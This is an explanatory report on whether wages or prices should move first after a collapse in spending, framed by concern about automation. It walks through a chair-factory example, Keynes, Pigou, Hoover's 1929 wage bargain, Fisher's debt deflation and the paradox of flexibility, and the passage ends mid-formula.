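# Raising Wages or Raising Prices After a Demand Collapse, and the Risk of a Deflationary Spiral in an Automated Economy

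## Four ways wages and prices can move after spending collapses

A demand collapse is a large fall in total spending that leaves workers and plant idle, as in the United States between 1929 and 1933. Wages and prices tend to fall in such a slump, and economists have long disagreed about how to respond. Some would let both fall until labour and goods are cheap enough to sell again. Others want the government to push one of them back up, but disagree about which to push first. The debate has revived because of concern that automation could take enough pay out of the economy to cause a collapse.

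A hypothetical factory sells 1,000 chairs a month at $100 each. Leaving materials aside, each chair takes four hours of work at $20 an hour, so monthly wages are $80,000. Rent and other fixed costs are $10,000, and the owner keeps the remaining $10,000. Then orders fall to 700 chairs. If the owner keeps everyone on and changes nothing else, the factory loses $20,000 a month.

The owner has three options. Laying off three workers in ten turns the loss into a profit of $4,000. Keeping all the staff and breaking even would take a 25% pay cut, to $15 an hour. Cutting the price to $90 would also let the factory break even if the lost customers came back. Mathae, Millard and colleagues (2019) used a survey of firms in 25 European countries and found that after a bad shock real firms were most likely to cut employment, then wages, then hours. After a good shock, wages came first, ahead of employment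 and hours.

A price cut can rescue one factory because buyers switch to it from its rivals, but all factories cannot gain this way at once. Muddy Water Macro, a teaching site at Washington University in St. Louis, explains that when apples get cheaper, people buy more apples and fewer oranges, but when everything gets cheaper, they have no reason to switch. Money incomes also fall, because what one person pays is what another person earns. Lower prices can still help indirectly, by making people's savings go further and lowering interest rates, and the case for letting prices fall rests largely on these effects.

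Pay cuts and layoffs spread in the same way. The chair makers spend less at the grocer's, so the grocer has less to spend elsewhere. How far this goes depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. With an MPC of 0.5, a worker who loses $100 spends $50 less, whoever would have received that $50 spends $25 less, and so on, until these cuts add up to $100. Including the original $100 of lost sales that led to the pay loss, total spending falls by $200, or $100 ÷ (1 − MPC).

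Measured marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) vary a good deal with the form in which households receive money. *Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which households spent 23 percent of a cash-like transfer within a month, but 61 percent when the money came on a card whose balance expired after three weeks. The MPC was high even among households with plenty of ready money, which is evidence against the common assumption that the poor spend and the comfortable save. These transfers were one-off gifts, and a lasting loss of pay would normally change spending by more than a single windfall of the same size.

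### Wages, shares and interest rates

The nominal wage is pay in money, and the real wage is what that pay buys. If a worker earns $20 an hour and a chair costs $100, an hour's work buys a fifth of a chair. If pay falls to $18 and the chair's price falls to $90, the nominal wage has dropped by 10 percent but the real wage is unchanged. The two can also move in opposite directions. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly compensation in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Consumer prices rose faster, so real hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent.

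The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the chair factory, workers get $80 of every $100 of sales, so their share is 80 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure, the percentage of nonfarm business output that goes to compensation. This was 52.9 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Falling prices also raise the real cost of borrowing. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A firm that borrows at 4 percent and expects prices to rise by 2 percent pays 2 percent in real terms. If it expects prices to fall by 3 percent, the same loan costs it 7 percent, since it must repay with dollars that have become harder to earn. A central bank would normally respond by cutting its own rate, but further cuts stop being useful below a point near zero, called the lower bound, because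 people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. With the central bank's rate at zero and everyone expecting prices to fall by 3 percent, the real rate stays at 3 percent however deep the slump.

### The grid

After spending collapses, wages and prices can move down or up, and either can move first, which makes four possible responses. Economists have no standard names for them. In this report, a response is wage-led if wages move first and prices follow, and price-led if prices move first and wages follow. Reflation means deliberately raising a price level that has fallen.

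The table shows the immediate effect of changing either pay or prices by 10 percent at the chair factory, before the other has adjusted.

| Response | Hourly pay | Price of a chair | Real wage | Left per chair after wages | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $20 | $100 | – | $20 | – |
| Pay cuts first (wage-led, down) | $18 | $100 | down 10% | $28 | Latvia's public-sector pay cuts of 2009 |
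| Price cuts first, pay held (price-led, down) | $20 | $90 | up 11% | $10 | United States, 1929–31 |
| Mandated raises first (wage-led, up) | $22 | $100 | up 10% | $12 | France, summer 1936 |
| Reflation first (price-led, up) | $20 | $110 | down 9% | $30 | United States, spring 1933 |

The real wage and the profit margin move in opposite directions in every row. Bhaduri and Marglin (1990), in *Unemployment and the real wage*, set out the reason in a single equation for how a firm sets its price:

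p = (1 + m) × b × w

Here w is hourly pay, b is the hours of labour needed to make one unit, and m is the profit markup on labour cost. The price of a chair is 1.25 × 4 × $20 = $100. Rearranging gives (1 + m) × (w/p) = 1/b. As long as the hours needed per chair stay the same, 1/b is fixed, so a higher real wage w/p requires a lower m.

Pay cuts and reflation therefore have similar effects at first, since both make labour cheaper relative to what it produces and widen margins. But pay cuts reduce money incomes. A worker on 160 hours a month at $20 earns $3,200, and an $800 mortgage payment takes a quarter of it. After a cut to $18, the same payment takes nearly 28 percent. Reflation leaves the payment at a quarter of the worker's pay, although goods in the shops cost more. If borrowers expect the movement in pay or prices to continue, pay cuts also raise the real interest rate, while reflation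 lowers it.

Mandated raises and price cuts with pay held steady both increase the real wage of people who keep their jobs, but they also squeeze the employer, who may then cut more jobs. Price cuts reduce revenue per chair, which makes fixed costs such as the $10,000 of rent harder to cover, while mandated raises keep revenue per chair up and put pressure on the employer only through the wage bill.

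If the lagging side catches up completely, the final wage and price don't depend on which moved first. Suppose the factory that had to pay $22 raises its price to $110. An hour's work again buys a fifth of a chair, and the owner again keeps 20 percent of the price. Reflation ends at the same $22 and $110 once workers win a matching raise. Pay cuts and price cuts both end at $18 and $90. The sides disagree about what happens to spending, jobs and debts in between, when either wages or prices have moved and the other has not. Some economists also doubt that the catching up brings the economy back to full employment.

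The table makes two simplifications. First, it treats labour as the only cost that varies with output. When prices rise because imported materials or energy cost more, the real wage can fall without any gain to the firm's margin. Second, it leaves out staff whom a firm must keep however little it makes. Bhaduri and Marglin note that with such staff the profit share rises and falls with capacity use. With a 25 percent markup and permanent staff equal to a tenth of the production workforce at full output, their formula gives a profit share of 12 percent at full capacity and about 8.6 percent at 70 percent of capacity. A collapse in spending therefore reduces profits even if wages and prices stay the same.

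The term "wage-led" already has another meaning in economics. Bhaduri and Marglin asked whether a higher real wage raises total demand, since it increases workers' spending but cuts profit margins and may discourage investment. They called an expansion wage-led when the extra consumption outweighs the lost investment, and profit-led when it does not. That idea, now usually called wage-led growth, is about the level of the real wage. In this report, a wage-led response is one in which wages move before prices, and when the first move is a pay cut, it lowers the real wage.

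### What decides which way the real wage goes

The grid assumes that one side moves first. When thousands of firms and workers are all adjusting at once, it is less obvious whether wages or prices will move faster. Lorenzoni and Werning (2023), in *Wage-Price Spirals*, studied the opposite case, a surge in spending, using a model in which firms can reset prices and unions can reset wages only occasionally. Firms aim for a real wage in line with what an extra hour of labour produces, and workers aim for one that makes the extra hour worth working. A firm raises its price if it thinks the real wage is too high, and a union asks for a higher wage if it thinks the real wage is too low.

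In a surge the two aims pull apart. Workers are busier and spending more, so they want a higher real wage. Firms run short of things other than labour, such as energy or microchips, so an extra hour of work yields less and they want a lower one. Both wages and prices go up. The real wage rises at first only if

α × (change in firms' aim) + (1 − α) × (change in workers' aim) > 0

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that gets closer to 1 the faster prices reset compared with wages. In the example that Lorenzoni and Werning work through, output rises 2 percent above its normal level, firms' aim falls by 2 percent, and workers' aim rises by 2.8 percent. Firms reset prices about once a quarter and unions reset wages about once a year, which puts α at roughly 0.94. The sum comes to about −1.7, so the real wage falls, even though workers have the larger grievance. If unions could reset wages as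 often as firms reset prices, α would be 0.5, the sum would be +0.4, and the real wage would rise.

Whether the real wage rises or falls therefore depends on how hard each side pushes relative to the other, including how fast each can act. The direction of the real wage is a poor guide to how much inflation there will be, because faster resetting of either wages or prices raises inflation in both. If the two pushes balance exactly, wages and prices rise together and the real wage stays the same.

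The model also applies to policies that act only on wages or only on prices. When only the firms' aim changes, prices rise faster than wages at first, and wages then follow. More generally, the direct effect on one side is larger than the reaction it causes on the other. This supports the signs in the table, where an order to raise pay should raise the real wage at first and a policy that works through prices should lower it. The model does not determine how long the gap lasts, which depends on how quickly the other side can respond.

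Lorenzoni and Werning's equations are linear, so although they did not model a collapse, the same weights apply to a fall in spending with the signs reversed. Where prices reset faster than wages, prices drop first, the real wage of those still in work rises, and margins shrink. Left alone after a collapse, such an economy would be in the row for price cuts with pay held. The survey by Mathae and colleagues gives a reason to expect wages to lag longer on the way down than on the way up, since firms respond to good times first with raises and to bad times first with layoffs. Economists who want wages and prices to fall freely see that lag as the main thing keeping people out of work.

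## The case for letting wages and prices fall

Supporters of letting wages fall treat labour much like any other good. They argue that workers cannot find jobs when pay is too high for what their work will currently fetch, just as chairs go unsold when their price is too high, and that a lower wage would bring the jobs back. A. C. Pigou, the Cambridge economist who defended this position between the wars, wrote in 1933 that free competition always pushes wages towards the level at which everyone has work. He thought unemployment persists only because demand keeps shifting and wages are slow to follow. Gallaway and Vedder (1987), in *Wages, Prices, and Employment*, treat this as the dominant opinion on the eve of the Great Depression and agree with it. Ludwig von Mises also held this view. He belonged to the Austrian school, which blames lasting unemployment on governments and unions that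 stop wages from adjusting.

Falling wages need not make workers poorer, since prices may fall as far as pay. If the chair factory holds pay at $20 an hour while prices drop, the seven workers in ten who keep their jobs get a raise in real terms, and the other three lose their wages entirely. Defenders of falling wages argue that pay cuts restore the lost jobs in three ways.

### Lower costs

At $20 an hour, the chair factory loses money on an order at $75 a chair, because the labour alone costs $80 a chair. At $18 an hour, the labour costs $72, so the factory has a reason to take the order and hire.

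If every employer cuts pay, however, competition may push prices down by the same proportion, leaving the real wage unchanged. Takami (2009), in *Revisiting the unemployment controversy*, explains that Pigou's 1933 answer to this problem relied on people whose money incomes do not fall, such as bondholders. Suppose that $70 of every $100 of income is wages and $30 is fixed. A 10 percent pay cut reduces total income to $93. If prices follow total income, they fall by 7 percent while pay falls by 10, so the real wage drops by about 3 percent and hiring becomes more attractive. But people with fixed incomes also have to spend what they gain from lower prices, or the extra output will not sell.

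### The Keynes effect

John Maynard Keynes agreed that a pay cut could raise employment, but he argued in *The General Theory* (1936) that the gain would come through the interest rate. Economists now call this the Keynes effect. Suppose people spend $1,000 billion a year and keep $250 billion of money on hand to do it. If wages and prices fall by 10 percent, they need only $225 billion to buy the same goods and services. They try to lend out the spare $25 billion or buy bonds with it, which drives interest rates down. Cheaper borrowing then leads firms to invest and hire.

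A later model of Pigou's, which Takami sets out, puts this in one equation. With prices moving in step with pay, it can be written as

w × F = M × V(r)

where w is the money wage, F is real output, M is the stock of money, and V is the number of times a year that each unit of money changes hands as income. V rises and falls with the interest rate r. If w drops while M stays the same, either output rises or V falls. Normally both happen: the interest rate falls, money circulates more slowly, and the extra investment raises output. At the lower bound the rate cannot fall. People simply hold the spare money, V drops by as much as w, and output does not change.

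Pigou resisted this conclusion, arguing in 1937 that a pay cut raises employment whether or not the interest rate falls. He reasoned that if pay fell and employment stayed the same, real income would be unchanged. The interest rate and total money income would then be unchanged too, and so would prices. But lower pay at the same prices means a lower real wage, so employers would hire more, contradicting the assumption that employment stayed the same. Nicholas Kaldor, an ally of Keynes, replied that Pigou had misread his own equations, under which employment rose only if the interest rate fell. A central bank could get the same result by creating money, so Kaldor called cutting wages "a piece of ritual". Pigou gave way in 1938, writing, "I now accept Mr. Kaldor's main contention".

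In Britain in the 1920s, the gold standard constrained the central bank and war debts limited public spending. The Bank of England had to keep interest rates high to protect the pound, so in practice they could not fall. Takami suggests that this is why Pigou kept looking for a way wage cuts could work without lower interest rates.

### The Pigou effect

Pigou's new answer is best known from his 1943 article "The Classical Stationary State". When prices fall, the money people already hold buys more. They are richer, so they save less of their income and spend more of it. This is the Pigou effect, also called the real-balance effect, and in theory it works even at the lower bound. In the version of the model that Takami reconstructs, the change in employment for a small change in the wage is then

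−(rise in saving when prices rise) ÷ (rise in saving when employment rises)

Both terms in the fraction are positive, so a lower wage always means more employment.

How much more people spend when wages and prices fall depends on how much money they hold relative to their income. Take a household with an income of $50,000 a year and $5,000 in the bank. If pay and prices both fall by 20 percent, its income buys what it did before, but its bank balance buys as much as $6,250 used to, a gain of $1,250. If the household spends an extra 5 cents a year for each dollar of added wealth, its spending rises by about $62 a year, or an eighth of one percent of its income. With $50,000 in the bank, the increase would be ten times as large.

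The table extends this to a whole economy. It uses the same 5 cents and an MPC of 0.5, so each dollar of new spending eventually raises total spending by two dollars.

| Money held, as a share of a year's income | Extra spending if prices fall 20% | Price fall needed to add 10% to spending | Time needed if prices fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% | 91% | 23 years |
| 50% | 1.25% | 67% | 10 years |
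| 100% | 2.5% | 50% | 7 years |

These figures overstate the effect because they leave out debts. Kalecki (1944), in *Professor Pigou on "The Classical Stationary State"*, pointed out that most money is bank deposits and that banks hold loans against them. When prices fall, depositors gain, but the banks' borrowers lose the same amount because their debts are fixed in dollars. He argued that falling prices therefore make the public richer overall only through money backed by gold. Government bonds would have the same effect, he noted, but Pigou's theory did not assume a national debt. If the gold stock is small compared with national wealth, prices would have to fall enormously to restore full employment, and Kalecki expected wholesale bankruptcy long before then. He thought employers themselves would press the government to stop the fall in wages.

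Gramm (1972) offers an answer to Kalecki's objection in *The Real-Balance Effect in the Great Depression*. He noted that economists often cite the slump as proof that the real-balance effect is negligible, because prices and incomes fell together. He thought newer monetary theory was a reason to re-examine this evidence, since it raised the possibility that bank deposits are net wealth after all. That would move an economy towards the lower rows of the table, where the price falls needed are still very large. A deeper doubt is that the effect can be too weak to clear markets even when no private debts back the money. The French economist Jean-Michel Grandmont showed this in 1983, according to Béraud (2003) in *Keynes et Pigou sur le salaire monétaire et l'emploi*.

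Pigou did not expect the process to run its course. He thought that governments would set minimum wages or start investing themselves, and that new inventions would revive private investment. Takami (2009) thought Pigou also meant the effect as a remedy for ordinary slumps. In *Managing the Loss*, Takami (2011) concluded instead that Pigou had come to treat his claim about full employment as pure theory and had accepted Keynes's framework for policy.

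### Hoover's bargain with industry

Supporters of the market-clearing view also argue that the worst slumps in history happened when something stopped wages from falling. Their main example is the United States after the stock market crash of 1929. That November, President Herbert Hoover called the heads of the largest industrial firms to the White House and asked them to hold wages steady or raise them, and to share out the available work by shortening the work week. In return, he would hold back union demands. Union leaders agreed the same day to withdraw some wage claims and promised not to strike.

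Ohanian (2009) argues in *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?* that Hoover started it. Prices fell while industrial pay did not, and by late 1931 real hourly earnings in manufacturing had risen by more than 10 percent. By September 1931, hours worked in manufacturing had fallen by more than 40 percent, as employment fell by about 30 percent and the workweek by about 20 percent. In farming, which had no bargain to hold up pay, real wages fell by about 25 percent between 1929 and 1931, and hours worked rose slightly. Ohanian also compares the slump with that of 1920–22, when consumer prices fell by about 20 percent, manufacturing pay fell by 19 percent, and output fell by only about 3 percent.

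To measure the damage, Ohanian built a model economy with two sectors. Manufacturing and similar industries had to pay the real wage and work the hours recorded between 1929 and 1931, while farming and the rest could hire at the market-clearing wage. In the model, GDP falls by about 18 percent and total hours by about 20 percent by the end of 1931. Ohanian argues that firms accepted such a bad deal because a union would have cost them more. The deal was worthwhile as long as a firm's chance of being unionised without it was at least 10 percent a year.

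The 18 percent depends heavily on the model's assumption that everyone expects industrial pay to stay about 7 percent above its old trend permanently. Firms therefore expect to need less capital, and investment collapses. Earlier work by Ohanian and Harold Cole used the same wages but treated them as temporary and put no limit on the workweek, and output fell by only about 4 percent. Permanence is a strong assumption because U.S. Steel and General Motors first cut pay in late 1931, although real industrial wages did stay above trend afterwards. Farm hours also fall by about 11 percent in the later model, but they actually rose.

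The size of Hoover's own effect on wages is also in doubt. Rose (2010), in *Hoover's Truce*, used conference attendance records and found that the conferences delayed pay cuts at only a small number of large firms, possibly because of the industries those firms were in. He found no such effect across industries. Dighe and Schmitt (2008), in *Did U.S. Wages Become Stickier Between the World Wars?*, estimated how manufacturing pay responded to output and prices month by month, and saw little sign that it became less flexible after 1929. Wholesale prices, however, responded much less to the slump than they had in 1920–22.

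The broader claim, that slow-moving wages deepened the Depression, has better support. Bernanke and Carey (1996), in *Nominal Wage Stickiness and Aggregate Supply in the Great Depression*, studied 22 countries and found that wages lagged well behind falling prices and that the resulting rise in real wages reduced output. Amaral and MacGee found a smaller effect in the United States. The average economy-wide real wage barely moved between 1929 and 1933, although real wages rose in some industries. In their model, tight money and sticky wages together explain only about a quarter of the fall in GDP.

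Roulleau-Pasdeloup and Zhutova (2022), in *Labor Market Policies in a Deep Recession*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ohanian. In their estimated model, Hoover's appeals against pay cuts made interest rates reach the lower bound later and stay there for less time.

### The adjusted real wage

Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway extended the argument to most of the twentieth century in *Out of Work* (1993). Because pay can rise without reducing employment if productivity rises with it, they used the adjusted real wage, which is the real hourly wage divided by output per hour. Over 1900–1989, a 1 percent rise in the adjusted real wage was associated with a rise of about a third of a percentage point in unemployment. They concluded that the downturn of 1929–30 would have been an ordinary recession if Hoover, and then Franklin Roosevelt with his New Deal wage rules, had not kept pay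 up.

The economist J. Bradford De Long objected that they had reversed cause and effect. A fall in sales can raise the adjusted real wage, which is the real wage divided by output per hour. This equals the labour share, or the total wage bill divided by the value of output. When the chair factory's orders fell from 1,000 to 700 and the owner kept everyone on, the wage bill went from 80 percent of sales to 114 percent. The adjusted real wage rose by 43 percent, although nobody's pay had changed.

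Taylor and Xue (2024), in *An Industry-Level Panel Analysis of Vedder and Gallaway's Adjusted Real Wage Model*, tested the thesis on monthly data for nine American industries from 1920 to 1938. Their car industry data illustrate the difficulty, because production dropped every November and December without matching changes in pay and employment, and the adjusted real wage jumped by 50 to 150 percent. They ran their tests with and without car makers, and used methods that allow for influence in both directions.

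They found that real wages and employment affected each other, as De Long had suspected. Even so, an unexpected rise in the adjusted real wage was followed by lower employment. The effect was largest after four to six months and gone after a little over a year. On average, a 10 percent rise went with 1.66 percent less employment, though in three of the nine industries, including chemicals, higher real wages went with higher employment.

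Taylor and Xue take this as support for the Austrian account, but the effect they estimate is small compared with the slump. Between autumn 1929 and summer 1932, the adjusted real wage in the industries they studied, excluding cars, rose by 54 percent and employment fell by 36 percent. At their estimated rate, that wage rise would reduce employment by only about 7 percent.

Defenders of letting wages and prices fall reply that the years after 1929 never tested falling wages, because employers held pay up while prices dropped. They consider 1921 and 1922 the fair test. In those years the adjusted real wage in the same industries fell by 42 percent, employment rose by 25 percent, and the recession ended with little government interference in the labour market. Few defenders rely on the Pigou effect.

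This view can still call for the central bank to act. Taylor and Xue note that Hayek's theory implied it should keep total spending steady, which would have meant acting against the collapse after 1929. Ohanian likewise concludes that, given Hoover's bargain, the Depression would have been much milder if monetary policy had kept prices from falling. If the problem was that pay stayed up while prices fell, keeping prices from falling would have held real wages down just as effectively as cutting pay.

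## How falling wages can shrink spending further

Critics of falling wages expect them to reduce total spending, while defenders expect spending to hold up, or at least to fall by less than pay does. Pay cuts move income from workers to people who spend less of it. If households and firms think more cuts are coming, they put off buying and borrowing. Debts stay the same while the incomes that cover them shrink. Firms then sell less and cut pay, prices or staff again. Economists call this cycle a deflationary spiral.

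### Keynes on pay cuts

In chapter 19 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes examined the effects of a fall in money wages. He accepted that a pay cut helps a single industry, because the industry can lower its prices while its customers have as much money as before. But he thought the classical economists had applied the same reasoning to all industries at once, even though the customers would then have taken pay cuts too. They had assumed that total spending would stay the same, which was the point in dispute.

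Keynes then took the case most favourable to wage cuts, in which every employer cuts pay, expects to sell more and hires. If output rises by $10 billion and people spend only $7 billion of the extra income, $3 billion of goods go unsold, and employers lay off the new staff. The expansion lasts only if people spend all their extra income or investment fills the gap. Keynes concluded that a pay cut can raise employment only by changing how much people spend out of their incomes, how profitable investment looks, or the interest rate.

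Pay cuts bring prices down somewhat, so real income moves away from workers, and also from business owners to people with fixed money incomes, such as bondholders. Keynes guessed that this would reduce spending, because the people who gain probably spend a smaller share of their income than those who lose. In a trading country, lower wages help exports, though each export then buys fewer imports. A general pay cut might make employers more optimistic, or it might set off strikes. Lower wages and prices also reduce the demand for money, which lowers the interest rate (the Keynes effect), but firms in debt may go bankrupt.

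The effect of a wage cut depends mostly on what people expect wages to do next. If they believe wages have hit bottom, they have a reason to build and buy before costs rise. If they expect wages to fall by 2 percent over the coming year, Keynes estimated, the effect is roughly the same as adding 2 percent to the interest they pay. The best kind of pay cut would therefore be a sudden one so deep that nobody expects it to last, but only a government ruling by decree could impose it. The worst would be a slow decline in which each extra 1 percent of unemployment brings another moderate cut, and Keynes thought it would be much better to keep wages rigidly fixed.

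Keynes had argued, before Kaldor pressed the same point on Pigou, that a central bank can lower the interest rate without any pay cuts. He wrote that only a "foolish person" would choose pay cuts, since they come unevenly, after bitter disputes, and fall hardest on workers with the least bargaining power. He added that only an "unjust person" would choose them, since people with fixed money incomes escape them, and only an "inexperienced person" would, since pay cuts increase the burden of debt, while new money reduces it.

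Keynes therefore favoured a stable general level of money wages, provided that a trading country lets its exchange rate move. Pay in particular industries could still change to draw workers from declining trades to growing ones. Over the long run he preferred slowly rising wages with steady prices to steady wages with slowly falling prices, partly because rising wages gradually reduce the burden of debt.

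### One economy, three ways

An invented economy with round numbers shows what Keynes's guess about spending depends on. Income is 100, and workers receive 60 of it. Workers have an MPC of 0.9 and owners an MPC of 0.4, so workers spend 54 and owners spend 16. Investment, government purchases and other spending add 30, which brings the total to 100. Other spending buys the same quantity of goods whatever happens to prices. If s is the labour share, output settles at

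output = 30 ÷ (0.6 − 0.5 × s)

The amount in brackets is the fraction of income that people save. They save a tenth of wages and six-tenths of profits, so a higher labour share lowers this fraction and raises output.

| What happens | Labour share | Output | Workers' real income | Owners' real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Pay falls 10%, prices unchanged | 54% | 91 | 49 | 42 |
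| Pay and prices both fall 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Prices fall 10%, pay unchanged | 67% | 112 | 75 | 37 |

When only pay falls, 6 in income moves from workers to owners. Workers spend 5.4 less and owners spend 2.4 more, so sales drop by 3. Firms then lay off workers, which reduces wages and sales further, until output settles at about 91. Workers lose 18 percent of their income, partly through the pay cut and partly through layoffs.

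This result comes entirely from the gap between the two MPCs. If owners spent as much of an extra dollar as workers do, output would stay at 100. The gap may well be smaller than 0.5, since Boehm and colleagues found a high MPC even among households with plenty of liquid savings. Wider margins might also lead firms to invest more, but other spending would have to rise by a tenth, from 30 to 33, to keep output at 100.

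If competition forces firms to pass on the whole pay cut as lower prices, real wages and margins return to where they started, and so does output. This leaves aside the effects of debts and expectations.

A price cut with pay held steady raises the real wage and takes output to about 112, but owners' money profits fall from 40 to about 34 even though they sell more. The chair factory would do worse, because it earns only $10 a chair after wages at a price of $90. If its sales rose by an eighth to 1,125 chairs, it would have $1,250 left after rent, compared with $10,000 before the slump. Firms in that position may lay people off or stop investing rather than expand. If other spending fell from 30 to 26.7, the whole gain in output would disappear.

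In the middle case, where pay and prices fall together, debts reduce output. Suppose workers owe owners a fixed 10 a year and other spending is 35, so output still starts at 100. After pay and prices fall by 10 percent, the payments are worth 11.1 in goods. Workers spend 1 less, owners spend 0.4 more, and output falls to about 98. A second round of 10 percent cuts lowers it to about 96.

Expectations of falling prices could do more damage. With the central bank's rate at zero, an expected 2 percent fall in prices makes the real interest rate 2 percent. If firms and households respond by cutting other spending by 1 unit, output drops by a further 3.3 units.

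### Debt deflation

If a household owes 200 percent of its yearly income, a 10 percent pay cut raises that to 222 percent without any new borrowing. The American economist Irving Fisher argued in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) that heavy debts followed by falling prices had done more to cause the great slumps than all other factors combined.

Fisher described a chain of nine links. When debtors or creditors become alarmed, debtors start to pay down debt, and some have to sell whatever they can. Repaying bank loans destroys deposits, which reduces the amount of money, and the remaining money changes hands more slowly. Prices then fall, which further reduces the net worth of businesses and bankrupts some of them. Profits fall too, and firms that are losing money cut output and jobs. People become pessimistic and hoard cash, so money circulates even more slowly. Finally,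 interest rates fall in money terms but rise in real terms.

Paying down debt leaves borrowers owing more in real terms if prices fall by a larger percentage than their debts do. "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe", Fisher wrote. By his estimate, Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 percent by March 1933, but each dollar bought about 75 percent more than in 1929. Their debts were therefore worth 0.80 × 1.75 = 1.4 times as much in goods as in 1929. Fisher used wholesale commodity prices. Consumer prices fell by only about a quarter, so the real debt rose by less than a tenth when measured against them.

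Fisher did not expect every slump to go this way, because he thought heavy debts and falling prices each do much less harm without the other. He compared an economy with few debts to a boat that rocks and then rights itself. With enough debt, the boat capsizes, and recovery comes only after almost universal bankruptcy has cleared the debts. His cure was reflation, which meant raising the price level to the average at which people had taken on their debts and holding it there.

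Wages hardly appear in Fisher's chain. Hansjörg Herr and Milka Kazandziska add them in a 2010 article, excerpted by MR Online as *Wages and Deflation in Japan*. They argue that a financial crash does not turn into cumulative deflation as long as pay keeps up with productivity, because firms' costs per unit then stay level and hold up prices. Once money wages fall, falling costs and falling prices can drive each other lower. In Japan, they note, labour costs per unit of output fell from the late 1990s while real hourly pay still rose. They read this as confirming Keynes's view that workers cannot lower their real wage by accepting lower money wages. But productivity was also rising, which would have pushed up real pay anyway.

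### The paradox of flexibility

Later economists modeled these links formally to find out whether faster-moving wages and prices would make slumps milder or worse. De Long and Summers (1986), in *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*, used a model in which different groups of workers sign pay contracts at different times. In the model, lower prices raise output, but the expectation of falling prices reduces output by raising the real interest rate, which economists call the Mundell effect. Simulations with realistic numbers suggested that more flexible prices might well make American output swing more widely.

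*Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing? Redux* (Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Schoenle, 2018) finds that more flexible prices make output more volatile after a demand shock if the central bank does not respond strongly to inflation. After a supply shock, more flexible prices always make output more volatile. Both results also hold when wages are sticky.

Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, modelled Fisher's argument. As Kalecki had noted, creditors gain what debtors lose when prices fall, so a spiral can occur only if debtors cut their spending by more than creditors raise theirs. In the model, impatient households borrow as much as they can from patient ones. When lenders lower the amount of debt they consider safe, borrowers have to pay down their debts at once. Savers must then spend more to replace the spending that borrowers cut, and they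 will do so only if the real interest rate falls.

The real rate that keeps the economy at full employment is the natural rate. If borrowers and savers each receive half of total income Y, the natural rate r is given by

1 + r = (½Y + new debt limit) ÷ (β × (½Y + old debt))

where β is the weight that savers give to next year's spending compared with this year's. Take Y as 100 and β as 0.96, which makes the natural rate about 4 percent in normal times. If the debt limit drops from 50 to 40, the natural rate falls to about −6 percent. A central bank that keeps prices steady cannot get below zero, so the economy is in a liquidity trap, a slump in which the natural rate is lower than the lower bound allows. Now let prices fall by 10 percent. The old debt is fixed in dollars, so it grows to 55.6 in goods, and the natural rate falls to about −11 percent. Falling prices have pushed it further out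 of the central bank's reach.

In the fuller version of the model, firms produce whatever people buy, and output falls by

(spending lost at first) ÷ (1 − χ × (μ + κ × d))

The top line is the part of the borrowers' cutback that lowering the interest rate to zero does not offset. χ is the share of households who are borrowers, μ is how much their income moves with output, d is their debt relative to income, and κ is the percentage by which prices fall for each 1 percent fall in output. Suppose a third of households are borrowers, they owe a year's income, and their income moves one for one with output.

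| Fall in prices for each 1% fall in output | Fall in output for each 1% of spending lost at first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 6% |

The more freely prices fall, the deeper the slump, which Eggertsson and Krugman call the paradox of flexibility. Lower prices make borrowers spend less, while savers have no reason to spend more because the interest rate is stuck at zero. If prices fall freely enough, the slump has no floor. Eggertsson and Krugman rule this case out by assumption, so their model describes a deeper slump rather than an endless spiral. The model also assumes that prices fall once and then hold steady, and it leaves out the expectation of further falls, which would deepen the slump.

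Anything else that lowers prices does the same damage in this kind of slump. If people become more willing to work, or productivity rises, prices fall, debts become harder to repay and total employment drops. Eggertsson had earlier named this the paradox of toil.

For simplicity, the model assumes that borrowers must repay all at once and spend every extra dollar they earn, and that there is no investment. Slower repayment would spread the fall in spending over a longer period.

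### The central bank's part, and what happens without one

Galí (2012), in *Notes for a New Guide to Keynes (I)*, returned to chapter 19 with the New Keynesian model, the standard framework in which firms and workers can reset prices and wages only from time to time. Employment in this model follows the equation

n = (x − R − a) ÷ (1 − α)

where n is employment compared with its normal level, x is a shock to demand, R adds up current and expected real interest rates, a is productivity, and α measures how quickly extra workers become less productive. The wage does not appear. A pay cut raises employment only if it lowers inflation and the central bank responds by lowering the real interest rate.

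Galí simulated a 1 percent cut in payroll tax, which lowers labour costs much as a pay cut does. When the central bank moved its interest rate by little more than one point for each point of inflation, employment hardly changed. When it moved the rate by two points, employment rose substantially. More flexible wages made employment more stable under every such rule, but under the weaker rule they left people worse off overall because wages and prices became more volatile.

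These simulations always leave the central bank free to act. Galí noted that a pay cut could reduce employment if the interest rate cannot fall and people expect lower inflation to follow. A country at the lower bound is in this position, and so is a small member of a currency union, because the shared central bank responds little to conditions there. *Understanding the Gains from Wage Flexibility* (Galí and Monacelli, 2016) found that cutting labour costs does much less for employment inside a currency union than outside one. More flexible wages also often reduced welfare, and were more likely to do so in a currency union.

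A country in a currency union can still gain by undercutting its neighbours. Kobielarz and Spallek (2026), in *Recessionary Wage Flexibility in a Monetary Union*, weighed this competitiveness channel against what they call the income channel. In their model, some households have no savings and spend all they earn. When wages fall, these households cut their spending at once, and most of the loss falls on home producers. Exports gain only as far as firms pass the lower wages on in their prices. In a simplified version, flexible wages make a slump worse whenever

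share of firms that can reprice at once < h × λ × c

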